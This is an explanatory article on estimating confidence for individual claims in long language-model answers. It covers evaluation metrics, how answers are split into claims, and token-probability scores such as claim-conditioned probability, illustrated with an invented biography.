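# Estimating confidence in individual claims within long language model answers

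## What a confidence score for a single claim means and how it is judged

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs, which usually mix true and false statements. Claim-level confidence estimation gives each claim in such an answer a number, which is higher when the claim is more likely to be true. A claim is a short statement that someone can judge true or false by itself, and a language model usually splits the answer into claims. Claim-level estimation is part of a wider field, uncertainty quantification, which at first dealt mainly with scores for whole answers.

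Suppose a user asks about Ilse Vermaas, an invented botanist, and a model writes:

> Ilse Vermaas was a botanist who grew up in Leiden. She studied at Utrecht University, joined the national herbarium in 1894 and catalogued the mosses of the North Sea dunes, work for which she won a royal medal.

In this example Vermaas really studied in Amsterdam, and she never won a medal. The other four claims are true. Suppose also that some method gives the six claims these confidence scores:

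| Claim | True or false | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vermaas was a botanist | True | 0.95 |
| She grew up in Leiden | True | 0.90 |
| She studied at Utrecht University | False | 0.85 |
| She joined the national herbarium in 1894 | True | 0.80 |
| She catalogued the mosses of the dunes | True | 0.60 |
| She won a royal medal | False | 0.30 |

The average of the six scores, 0.73, would be a fair summary of the whole answer, since two thirds of the claims are true. But it would not help a reader who wants to know where Vermaas studied. With only that score, the reader could either accept all six claims, including the two that are false, or reject them all and lose four true ones.

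Real answers are longer, which makes the problem worse. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on biographies and on topics in science and geography. Answers contained about 25 claims, of which 65% to 79% were true, depending on the model and the subject, so each answer had roughly five to nine false claims. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) point out that a few false claims are very hard to spot when most of the surrounding text is correct.

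In *CLUE*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) use the term "information entanglement" for the mixing of sure and unsure content under one score. In their example, a model answers the question of who founded Apple four times, in one sentence each time. One whole-sentence measure gave the four answers almost the same uncertainty, between 0.81 and 0.84. Separate scores for the pieces of information ranged from 0.004, for the names of the three founders, to nearly 8, for one founder's sale of his stake. The researchers also asked crowd workers to choose which of two items was more relevant to a question. The workers rejected the item with the higher uncertainty in 91% of cases when the items were single concepts, and in 58% when they were full sentences. Because the workers judged relevance rather than truth, this result gives only indirect support for scoring smaller units.

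### Where the numbers come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token; sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is why one prompt can yield different answers. The chosen token joins the text and the computation runs again. The *token probability* of a word is the number the model gave it at its own step, and the probability of a whole passage is the product:

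P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ … y_T are the tokens of the answer. For example, after "She studied at", a model might assign a probability of 0.50 to "Utrecht", 0.30 to "Amsterdam" and 0.15 to "Leiden". Each probability depends on the earlier text, including any errors in it.

This procedure does not involve looking up facts. Fluent text that turns out to be false is called *hallucination*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), uses the word both for content that conflicts with known facts and for content that the supplied documents do not support. Only the first sense matters for a biography that the model writes from memory, without supplied documents.

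Many scoring methods also use a second, smaller model called an *entailment model*. It takes two texts and returns three probabilities: that the first implies the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. "Vermaas spent her childhood in Leiden" implies "Vermaas grew up in Leiden", contradicts "Vermaas grew up in Paris", and is neutral towards "Vermaas won a medal". The order of the texts matters because a full biography can imply a short claim, but not the reverse. An entailment model compares the texts only with each other, so if both wrongly say that Vermaas grew up in Utrecht, it will still find that they agree.

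*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available signals into four families. Token-level methods compute a score from the probabilities of the words that express the claim, so they need access to those probabilities. Verbalized confidence is the model's written statement of how sure it is, and needs only text. Semantic-similarity methods generate more answers to the same prompt and measure how much they agree with the claim. Most of these also need only text, but several times as much. Methods based on internal mechanisms examine the numbers inside the network while it generates the answer, often with a small trained classifier called a probe, and need access to the network itself.

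A method that needs token probabilities or internal states is *white-box*, and a method that needs only text is *black-box*. Some researchers, including Liang and colleagues, use *gray-box* for methods that need token probabilities but not internal states. White-box methods are not always feasible. Bouchard and colleagues, for example, had to leave Llama 4 out of their one white-box comparison because the service they ran it through did not expose token probabilities.

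### Probable words and true claims

"Confidence" can mean either the probability that a claim is true or the probability that the model would write those words at that point in the text. Token probabilities directly measure how likely the wording is, but they are at best indirect evidence that the claim is true.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) distinguished the probability GPT-3 gives to a particular wording from the probability it gives to the underlying claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model's probability for the claim is high. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "was a botanist", 0.30 to "was a plant scientist" and 0.25 to "studied plants for a living". Together, these wordings give a probability of 0.95 to much the same fact. Adding up the paraphrases works in a case this small, but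 Lin and colleagues note that the set of possible paraphrases for a complex claim is vast and has no clear boundary.

Fadeeva and colleagues find that a single token probability mixes three kinds of uncertainty: which topic comes next, such as the university or the year of graduation; which word to use for the same thing, such as "art" or "painting"; and which fact to state, such as whether a degree was in painting, acting or sculpture. The first two are noise, because only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the claim is true.

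In one example, a biography of the singer Madonna wrongly credits her with 20 Grammy Awards. A score computed by multiplying the token probabilities missed the false number and flagged a correct claim.

Scores based on meaning instead of words can go wrong in a related way. In the Apple example from Wang and colleagues, the claim that Ronald Wayne sold his stake in the company had the highest uncertainty, even though it is true. The uncertainty was high because only one of the four sampled answers mentioned the sale, but a model may leave out a fact for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

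A confidence score, whatever its source, is evidence whose value has to be measured by comparing scores with claims that people or an automatic fact-checker have already labelled true or false. These labels also contain errors.

### Ranking and calibration

Confidence scores can be tested for two separate properties. *Ranking* is good when true claims score above false ones. *Calibration* is good when scores match how often claims are true, so that 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true.

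The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with half credit for ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Vermaas biography has four true claims and two false ones, which make eight true–false pairs. The false claim about the medal scores 0.30, below all four true claims, so four pairs are in the right order. The false claim about Utrecht scores 0.85, below the true claims at 0.95 and 0.90 but above those at 0.80 and 0.60, which adds two more. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

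For calibration the ideal is that, among all claims with score p, a share p is true, for every p. Real claims seldom share exactly the same score, so evaluators group them into bins and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of true claims there. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, acc(b) is the share of claims in the bin that are true, and conf(b) is their mean score. If all six Vermaas claims are in one bin, the mean score is 0.73, the accuracy is 0.67 and the ECE is 0.07.

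That excellent-looking figure is mostly an artefact of the single bin, in which the high scores of the false claims cancel the low scores of the true ones. With five bins of width 0.2, the same six scores give an ECE of 0.27. Six claims are far too few to estimate calibration, but ECE depends on the bins even with more data, so two ECE figures are comparable only if the evaluators binned in the same way.

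The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each claim's confidence score and its truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. For the six claims it is 0.17, and about 70% of that comes from the false Utrecht claim, which was scored 0.85. Lin and colleagues explain that the Brier score combines calibration with sharpness, meaning how far the confidence scores move away from the average towards 0 and 1. A perfectly calibrated method can therefore still have a Brier score above zero.

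Good ranking and good calibration do not imply each other. If every Vermaas claim had the score 0.67, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because the scores would no longer distinguish between the claims. Dividing the original scores by ten would instead leave the AUROC at 0.75, because the order would not change, but would raise the one-bin calibration gap to 0.59.

Bouchard and colleagues found something close to this division by ten in their tests. One of their scores, PageRank, treats claims and sampled answers as a network and measures how central each claim is. For one model's answers on science and geography, it had the best AUROC of any method, 0.67, but its ECE was above 0.6 throughout. This is probably because PageRank values add up to one across the whole network, so each is tiny, while about 70% of the claims are true.

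Researchers report ranking far more often than calibration. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which trains a model to attach confidence to the claims in its long answers, reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC but emphasizes AUROC most.

A fair argument for this preference is that a developer with some labelled claims can adjust the scores to match the observed frequencies without changing their order, but this adjustment can't fix a bad order. Order is also enough for a tool that only highlights the lowest-scoring tenth of the claims. But when a reader sees "85%" next to a sentence and takes it at face value, the number itself must also be accurate.

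### When false claims are rare

AUROC does not depend on how many claims are false, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is. *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision–recall curve, does depend on it. When the aim is to find false claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method flags. The curve shows how precision changes as the threshold rises and recall grows.

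If we flag claims in the Vermaas biography from the lowest score upwards, the first is the false claim about the medal, so precision is 1. We then flag the true claims about the mosses and the herbarium before reaching the other false claim, about Utrecht. Two of the four flags are now correct, so precision is 0.5. The average of the two precisions, 0.75, is a standard estimate of the PR-AUC. Random scores would give about 0.33, the share of claims that are false.

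Suppose a longer text has ten true claims for each true one in the table, with the same scores, so that it contains 40 true claims and still only two false ones. The AUROC is again 0.75, but flagging the false claim about Utrecht now means flagging 20 true claims first. Precision at that point drops to 0.09, and the PR-AUC falls to 0.55. The AUROC doesn't reflect this extra work for the person checking the flags. For this reason, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of hallucination detectors, reports PR-AUC beside AUROC, noting that correct answers often outnumber hallucinated ones.

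The same property makes PR-AUC hard to compare across studies. A model that errs less often tends to produce a lower figure for the same quality of ranking. The figure also depends on which class counts as positive. Liang and colleagues use correct outputs, while Wang and colleagues use hallucinated ones. With true claims as the positive class, the six Vermaas scores give a PR-AUC of 0.89 rather than 0.75, but the chance level is also higher, at 0.67.

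### All answers together, or one answer at a time

An evaluation normally covers hundreds of answers, and there are two ways to form the true–false pairs for AUROC. *Pooled AUROC* compares every true claim with every false one across all answers. *Within-answer AUROC* compares only claims from the same answer, then averages over answers. A reader deciding which claims in a single biography to trust needs the within-answer version.

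A method can have a high pooled AUROC and still do no better than chance within each answer. Suppose an answer about a famous person has nine true claims and one false, and an answer about an obscure person has one true claim and nine false. A crude method gives every claim in the first answer a score of 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.1. Pooling the claims gives 100 pairs of a true claim and a false one. The true claim scores higher in 81 pairs, 18 pairs are ties and earn half credit, and the false claim scores higher in one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But because all ten claims within each answer have the same score, the within-answer AUROC is 0.5, and the scores don't help a reader decide which claims in that answer to doubt.

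In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) use this crude method as a control, copying the score for the whole answer onto each part. Any claim-level method should beat that control before anyone credits it with locating errors.

Pooling can inflate results for whole responses too. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.732 for one score on one dataset, and 0.793 after adding responses to prompts that had asked for falsehoods. The higher figure partly measures how well the score distinguishes which prompt the model received.

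Amit and colleagues call the pooled version "macro" and the within-answer version "micro". Machine-learning papers more commonly do the reverse, using "macro" for an average over groups and "micro" for a pool of all items, so readers have to check the definition in each paper.

Measurements of ranking within answers have been discouraging. Amit and colleagues gave more than 50 models tasks with a single correct long output, such as multiplying matrices or translating DNA sequences, so that a program could label every unit without error. For many models, the within-answer AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.7. These figures may not carry over to factual claims, such as those in a biography, but they show that ranking within an answer can be weak even when the labels are beyond dispute.

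Within-answer AUROC has practical drawbacks. It is undefined when an answer's claims are all true or all false, which can be common. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) scores groups of questions about documents, and in one of its datasets 100 of the 256 documents contained only one class. AUROC is also noisy when one class has few examples. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on small models that got only 5 to 12 of 200 questions right, and the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. A 25-claim answer with five to nine false claims has similarly few examples of the rarer class, so its AUROC is weak evidence of how good a method is, and methods need to be compared on their average over many answers.

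## Splitting an answer into claims

The previous section took the six claims about Vermaas as given. In a real system, a program has to split the answer into claims. How it does this determines how many claims there are, what each one asserts and which words of the answer each one covers, and so affects every score that follows.

### From one sentence to a list of claims

Suppose the second sentence of the Vermaas biography had also contained an opinion:

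> She studied at Utrecht University, joined the national herbarium in 1894 and catalogued the mosses of the North Sea dunes, her finest work, for which she won a royal medal.

A splitter first cuts the answer into sentences, so that a language model handles one short text at a time and each claim has a known place in the answer. It then prompts the model to list the facts in each sentence. This practice goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measures the share of facts in a text that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The paper defines an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The researchers found whole sentences too coarse because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 such facts, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their program sends each sentence to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, with the instruction "Please breakdown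 the following sentence into independent facts" and several worked examples.

With a prompt of this kind, a model might return seven claims for the Vermaas sentence:

- She studied at Utrecht University.
- She joined the national herbarium.
- She joined the national herbarium in 1894.
- She catalogued the mosses of the North Sea dunes.
- The North Sea dunes have mosses.
- The moss catalogue was her finest work.
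- She won a royal medal.

The overlapping herbarium claims and the obvious remark about mosses resemble claims in the FActScore examples. One example splits half a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into five claims, each a little longer than the last, from "Collins became an astronaut" to a version that adds NASA, the third group and 1963. Another includes "Willie Nelson is an artist" among the facts about a music producer.

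None of the seven claims includes Vermaas's name. *Decontextualization* rewrites a claim so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. "She" becomes "Ilse Vermaas", and "the national herbarium" becomes "the Dutch national herbarium", since many countries have one. Some systems rewrite the sentence first and then split it. *DnDScore* (2024) compared the two orders and found little difference for biographies by GPT-4. Rewriting first gave 79.9 claims per biography, compared with 77.7 for splitting first, and the original text supported 96% to 97% of the claims in either order.

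A filter then removes opinions and anything else that nobody could check, in this case the claim about her finest work. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a collection of ChatGPT answers with human labels, sorts claims into four categories: factual, opinion, non-claim and other. Of 678 claims, 661 were factual, so a filter that never removed anything would be right 97.5% of the time. A better test of a filter is how many of the other 17 it removes.

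Another option is to extract only verifiable claims from the start. A system called VeriScore does this, but it can discard too much. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of an answer about a Russian fighter jet that ends with a sentence on what the aircraft's success will depend on. VeriScore extracts nothing from that sentence.

An entailment model can find duplicates. If two claims imply each other, they have the same content and one can be deleted. If only one implies the other, it already includes the other's content. For example, joining the herbarium in 1894 implies joining it, and cataloguing the mosses of the dunes implies that the dunes have mosses. Deleting the two implied claims leaves four. But if the year is wrong, the remaining herbarium claim is false even though Vermaas did join. Merging duplicates is even more important for methods that pool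 claims from several resampled answers. For these methods, Bouchard and colleagues had a language model go through the answers one by one and add only new claims to a common list.

The last step links each claim to the tokens that expressed it. Only white-box methods need this link. Fadeeva and colleagues show a model the claim and the original sentence, and ask it to list the words that help derive the claim, in their original order. The result for the Vermaas sentence could look like this:

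| Claim | Matched words |
|---|---|
| Ilse Vermaas studied at Utrecht University | studied at Utrecht University |
| Ilse Vermaas joined the Dutch national herbarium in 1894 | joined the national herbarium in 1894 |
| Ilse Vermaas catalogued the mosses of the North Sea dunes | catalogued the mosses of the North Sea dunes |
| Ilse Vermaas won a royal medal | won a royal medal |

Besides "She" and a connecting "and", the four claims omit only "her finest work, for which she". The filter is meant to remove the opinion, but losing "for which" also removes the link between the medal and the moss catalogue.

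### How finely to split

Different splitting methods can produce very different numbers of claims from the same text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several methods to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, depending on the method. Yet the measured share of claims supported by Wikipedia was 33.0% for both the method that produced the fewest claims and the one that produced the most. The outlier, at 24.1%, was a method based on grammatical parsing, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil". In this test, the share depended less on the number of claims than on whether they were sensible.

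Wanner and colleagues judge a decomposition by three properties: *coherence* (the original sentence asserts each claim), *coverage* (the claims leave nothing out), and *atomicity* (no claim can be divided further). Their summary measure, DecompScore, is the number of claims that the original sentences support, averaged across texts. The highest score, 42.3, came from a prompt with examples that the researchers split by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things.

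DecompScore is not enough by itself for confidence scoring, because it rises whenever a splitter adds a claim that the sentence supports, even if the claim is obvious or repeats another. The study's more useful finding for developers is that the examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced identical claims for a test sentence about the mathematician John Nash.

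People tend to split text into fewer claims than models do. When annotators for Min and colleagues revised the claims InstructGPT had split out, they merged claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%. In *Factcheck-Bench*, ChatGPT and human annotators found different numbers of claims in 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT found more in 48 of those.

Splitting text into finer claims does not always help programs that check it against documents. Hu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts. On statements from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. The researchers traced the losses to splitters leaving out context, wording claims vaguely, splitting too much and changing the meaning. FActScore's splitter was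 more prone to splitting too much, and VeriScore's to leaving out context.

Revising the claims can repair some of the damage done by splitting. On a set of ChatGPT answers, a checker built on GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 65.3% without splitting and 57.9% with FActScore's splitter. When a model looked for errors in the claims and the splitter used this feedback to revise them, balanced accuracy rose to 67.0%.

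Other studies of document checking reached similar conclusions. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain from splitting, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found gains only when each small claim came with its own evidence. Two other papers propose ways to limit splitting. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small model to choose the claim size that suits a particular checker, after finding that some checkers work best on claims larger than FActScore's. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets formal limits that a program can verify.

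Most of these results are about verdicts on whole passages or statements, so they are only indirect evidence about confidence scores for single claims. A reader who wants to know which detail to doubt needs fairly small claims, and Bouchard and colleagues generally got better results when they scored claims rather than sentences. But it makes sense to stop splitting when another split would separate words that depend on each other for their meaning.

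### Compound claims

In the earlier table, the claim that Vermaas grew up in Leiden has a score of 0.90, and the claim that she catalogued the mosses has a score of 0.60. Suppose these scores are accurate probabilities and a splitter keeps the two as one claim. The probability that both are true is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 if the claims are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60 if they are not.

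A score of 0.54 is correct for the combined claim, so combining the two doesn't necessarily make calibration worse. But the reader can no longer tell the safe half from the doubtful one. If the system warns about every claim below 0.7, the warning will also cover the part about Leiden.

Compound claims are worst for scores that multiply token probabilities, because each extra word can only lower the product. They also lower scores based on resampling, since a new answer has to imply both parts of the claim to count as support. A model that judges the claim directly can instead rate it too highly. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

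### Trivial claims

Suppose a splitter adds four obvious truths, such as "Utrecht University is a university", to the six Vermaas claims, and a scoring method gives each addition 0.99. There are now eight true claims and two false ones, which make 16 true–false pairs. Six of the original eight pairs were in the right order, and so are all eight new ones. The AUROC therefore rises from 0.75 to 14/16, or 0.875, even though the method is no better at finding the two errors.

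The ECE also improves, falling from 0.27 to 0.16 with the same five bins as before, and the Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.10. The PR-AUC for finding false claims stays at 0.75, because the new claims all score above the two errors and so don't change the precision at which either error is found. A large gap between AUROC and PR-AUC can therefore be a sign of padding, but it also appears when errors are rare in an unpadded answer.

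FActScore and its open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), give every claim equal weight. "Willie Nelson is an artist" therefore counts as much as the claim that a producer worked with him. If the producer never did, the statement about Nelson is true but irrelevant. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled about one in ten claims in ChatGPT's biographies "irrelevant", meaning that the claim depended on an earlier false claim or was off topic. Counting such claims as true makes an answer look more accurate than it is.

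Trivial claims can make any confidence signal look better than it is, but they help some signals more than others. A model that states its confidence will probably express high confidence that Utrecht University is a university. Resampling may give the same claim a low score if the new answers do not mention Utrecht. Padding an answer with trivial claims can therefore change which method appears best.

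### Repeated claims

A splitter that repeats a claim also repeats any error in it. Suppose the false claim about the medal appears in three wordings, each scored 0.30. There are now four true claims and four false ones, and 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is again 0.875. If the splitter instead repeats the false claim about Utrecht, scored 0.85, 10 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.625. In both cases the answer and the scoring method are unchanged, but the share of true claims falls from 67% to 50%.

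Repetition also makes a test set look larger than it is, because three wordings of one claim are not three independent observations. Confidence intervals that treat them as independent will be too narrow.

Most signals score each claim separately, so repeated claims distort averages and test results more than they distort individual scores. Graph-based scores such as PageRank are an exception, because an extra copy of one claim changes the graph and can change the other claims' scores.

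When one claim contains another, as with the two about the herbarium, labelling also becomes a problem. Min and colleagues told annotators to judge only what the longer claim adds. If a man won an Academy Award in 2013, but not a Grammy, they were to mark "He won the Grammy Award" as unsupported and "He won the Grammy Award in 2013" as supported. An automatic checker that evaluates the second claim by itself should reject it, so scores can look wrong simply because the labels follow a different rule.

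### Lost context

The Vermaas sentence links the medal to her catalogue of mosses. If she had won a royal medal for swimming instead, the sentence would be false, but the extracted claim "Ilse Vermaas won a royal medal" would be true.

Names can cause the same problem. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A checker compared each claim with documents about everyone with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a document about the right person. With FActScore's claims, the checker was right in 68.7% of cases overall, but in only 22.4% of those labelled "not supported" by humans. False claims often passed because they were true of a namesake.

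One proposal is to rewrite each claim as a "molecular fact", which contains just enough context to stand alone. A model first decides whether a name is ambiguous and what kind of detail, such as a profession or birth year, would resolve the ambiguity. It then adds that detail to the claim. This raised accuracy to 74.7% overall and to 38.8% on unsupported claims. A simpler prompt did slightly better overall, at 76.2%, but in a sample of 25 rewritten claims, 56% contained unnecessary detail, compared with 24% for molecular facts.

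Adding unnecessary detail to a simple claim turns it back into a compound one. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. If a source confirms the date but does not call the album a compilation, a checker may reject the whole claim. In a separate experiment, such additions caused a supported claim to fail in 1.7% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the prompt.

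The context lost in splitting an answer matters most when a model judges each claim in isolation. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) asked three models whether each claim was true, once by itself and once with the passage or prompt it came from. Adding the context raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.09 in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and made no difference in the other two. Some of this gain may come from other information the passage gives about the subject, rather than from making the claim's meaning clearer.

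Token probabilities are less prone to this fault because the model computes them from all the preceding text. But a score computed for the sentence as the model wrote it may not match a true-or-false label assigned to the extracted claim.

### Rewording and the link to tokens

When splitters and rewriters change words, the new words may have no counterpart in the answer, as with "Dutch" in "the Dutch national herbarium". For the model Vicuna 13b, Fadeeva and colleagues could not match about 5% of claims to the original text, because the matching model either gave no answer or listed words that were not in the text. They left these claims out of their tests. A live system that did the same would show some claims without a score, about one per 25-claim answer at this rate.

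A successful match can also give a misleading probability. Suppose the splitter turns "joined the national herbarium in 1894" into "joined the herbarium in the 1890s", and the matcher links the date to "1894". The model may have given 0.25 to "1894" and a total of 0.70 to the other years of that decade. The token probability of 0.25 then makes the claim look doubtful, although the model's probabilities for the 1890s add up to 0.95.

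This fault affects token-based scores and probes. Black-box methods do not need the link, but they are still less reliable if the rewording changes what the claim asserts.

### Checking a decomposition

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* offers a starting point for an audit. It scores each claim for verifiability, faithfulness to the sentence and clarity, and each set of claims for coverage and uniqueness. A developer can run the following checks on a few dozen answers before trusting any confidence score:

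- Remove refusals before splitting. The biographies that Wanner and colleagues used included replies in which a model said it had no information about the person, and the splitters processed these too.
- Test whether the original sentence implies each claim, giving the entailment model enough earlier text to resolve pronouns. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting claims that fail. For their own splitter, this removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography. An entailment model is probably good enough for the job, since its counts of supported claims correlated almost perfectly with those of a larger language model.
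- Mark the words of the answer that belong to at least one claim, then read what remains. Names, numbers and words such as "because" or "for which" should not be left over.
- Look for claims that could be half true. Several verbs, several dates or the word "and" are warning signs.
- Give someone the claims without the answer and ask who or what each one refers to. Then show them the answer and ask whether the meaning has changed.
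- Use an entailment model to group claims that repeat or contain one another. Compute AUROC with all the claims and again with one claim from each group.
- Take out claims that tell the reader nothing about the subject, and compute AUROC and PR-AUC again. If a different scoring method now comes first, the original comparison depended on padding.
- For token-based scores and probes, report the share of claims with no match. Label some of them by hand to see whether they are false more often than the rest.
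- Split the same answers with a second prompt that uses different examples, and repeat the comparison of scoring methods. If the order of the methods changes, the difference between them is too small to separate from the effect of the splitter.

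## Scoring claims from token probabilities

Once a program has matched a claim to its words in the answer, the confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the probabilities the model computed while writing those words, because the program doesn't have to request a second answer or ask the model another question. These probabilities also reflect the choice of wording and topic, and most research on this signal tries to remove those influences.

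### Three simple scores

Fadeeva and colleagues use three simple scores as baselines. For a claim C, x_j is the word at position j, x_{<j} is all the text before it, and |C| is the number of words in the claim:

Product(C) = ∏_{j∈C} P(x_j | x_{<j})

Perplexity(C) = exp( −(1/|C|) × Σ_{j∈C} log P(x_j | x_{<j}) )

Maximum entropy(C) = max_{j∈C} ( −Σ_v P(v | x_{<j}) × log P(v | x_{<j}) )

The product of the word probabilities is the probability the model gives to the claim's full wording. Researchers often call it *maximum probability*, a name based on the assumption of greedy decoding. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the word probabilities, so it depends less on length. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the candidate words at one position, including those it did not choose. The claim's score is the highest entropy among its positions.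 A high product indicates confidence, while high perplexity or entropy indicates doubt.

Here are the three scores for two claims from the Vermaas biography, with invented probabilities:

| Claim | Word probabilities | Product | Perplexity | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She studied at Utrecht University (false) | studied 0.60, at 0.95, Utrecht 0.50, University 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
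| She catalogued the mosses of the North Sea dunes (true) | catalogued 0.30, the 0.90, mosses 0.60, of 0.80, the 0.95, North 0.70, Sea 0.99, dunes 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 1.54 |

All three scores rate the true claim as more doubtful than the false one, although for perplexity the difference is tiny.

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer claims lower scores. Five words with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.77, and twenty such words have a product of 0.36. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) warns that using summed token scores, which are the logarithm of this product, can confuse uncertainty with verbosity. Perplexity corrects for length, but it can hide one improbable word among many probable ones. In an example from *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), Gemma 7B had to name the most widely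 spoken language that is not an official language of the United States. Its wrong answer began with "Spanish", which had a low probability, but every later word had a high one, so scores based on the raw probabilities made the answer look reliable.

The other reason is that uncertainty about wording or topic lowers the probabilities even when the model is not uncertain about the fact. In the example, "catalogued" has a probability of only 0.30 because "described", "recorded" and similar verbs would have fit equally well. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with an opinion question put to a small Qwen model. The token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, although the sampled answers all took the same position.

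### Deriving claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) to leave out both kinds of hesitation. It takes the kind of fact as given and measures how much of the model's probability goes to the version it wrote:

CCP(x_j) = P( meaning of x_j | x_{<j}, claim type of x_j )

The "claim type" is the kind of fact, such as a person's profession or year of graduation. The probability of a meaning given its claim type equals the probability of the meaning and the type together, divided by the probability of the type. If each meaning belongs to only one type, the numerator is the probability of the meaning. The numerator then adds up the probabilities of the candidate words that would express the same fact, and the denominator adds up the probabilities of all the candidate words that would express a fact of the same type.

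No list of such words exists, so the method uses an entailment model to find them:

1. Take the ten most probable words at the position, including the one the model wrote. Because models generate pieces of words, the program first extends the most probable pieces into whole words.
2. Substitute each alternative for the original word, keeping the earlier words of the claim, and let the entailment model compare the new text with the original.
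3. If the new text implies the original, count the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as a rival version of the same fact. If it is neutral, treat it as a different type of claim and ignore it.
4. Divide the probability of the words that keep the meaning by the probability of those that keep or contradict it.

In symbols:

CCP(x_j) = Σ_{implies} P(x_j^k | x_{<j}) / Σ_{implies or contradicts} P(x_j^k | x_{<j})

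where x_j^k is the k-th candidate for position j.

Suppose the biography also contains the claim "Her father was a physician in Leiden", and the model had these candidates for the profession:

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| physician | 0.35 | same meaning |
| doctor | 0.25 | same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.15 | contradicts |
| volunteer | 0.25 | neutral |

The words that keep the meaning have a total probability of 0.60, and adding "lawyer" brings the total to 0.75. CCP is therefore 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, compared with a raw probability of 0.35. The calculation excludes "volunteer" because a physician can also be a volunteer. In a real example from the paper, the candidates for a year included "Norway", which the entailment model correctly labelled neutral.

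Function words such as "her", "was" and "in" automatically get a CCP of 1. The score for the claim is the product over its words. If "father" has a CCP of 0.95 and "Leiden" has 0.90, the claim about the physician gets 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68. (The paper reports one minus this product, as a measure of uncertainty.)

CCP can also correct the order of the two claims in the earlier table. "Utrecht" stays at 0.50, because the other candidates are different universities and so contradict it. "Catalogued" rises to 1 if none of the other verbs contradicts it. If every other content word has a CCP of 0.95, the false claim scores 0.45 and the true one 0.81.

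The result depends heavily on the entailment labels. If the entailment model wrongly labeled "doctor" as contradicting "physician", the CCP for that word would fall from 0.80 to 0.35/0.75, or 0.47. If it labeled "volunteer" as contradicting "physician", the CCP would be 0.60.

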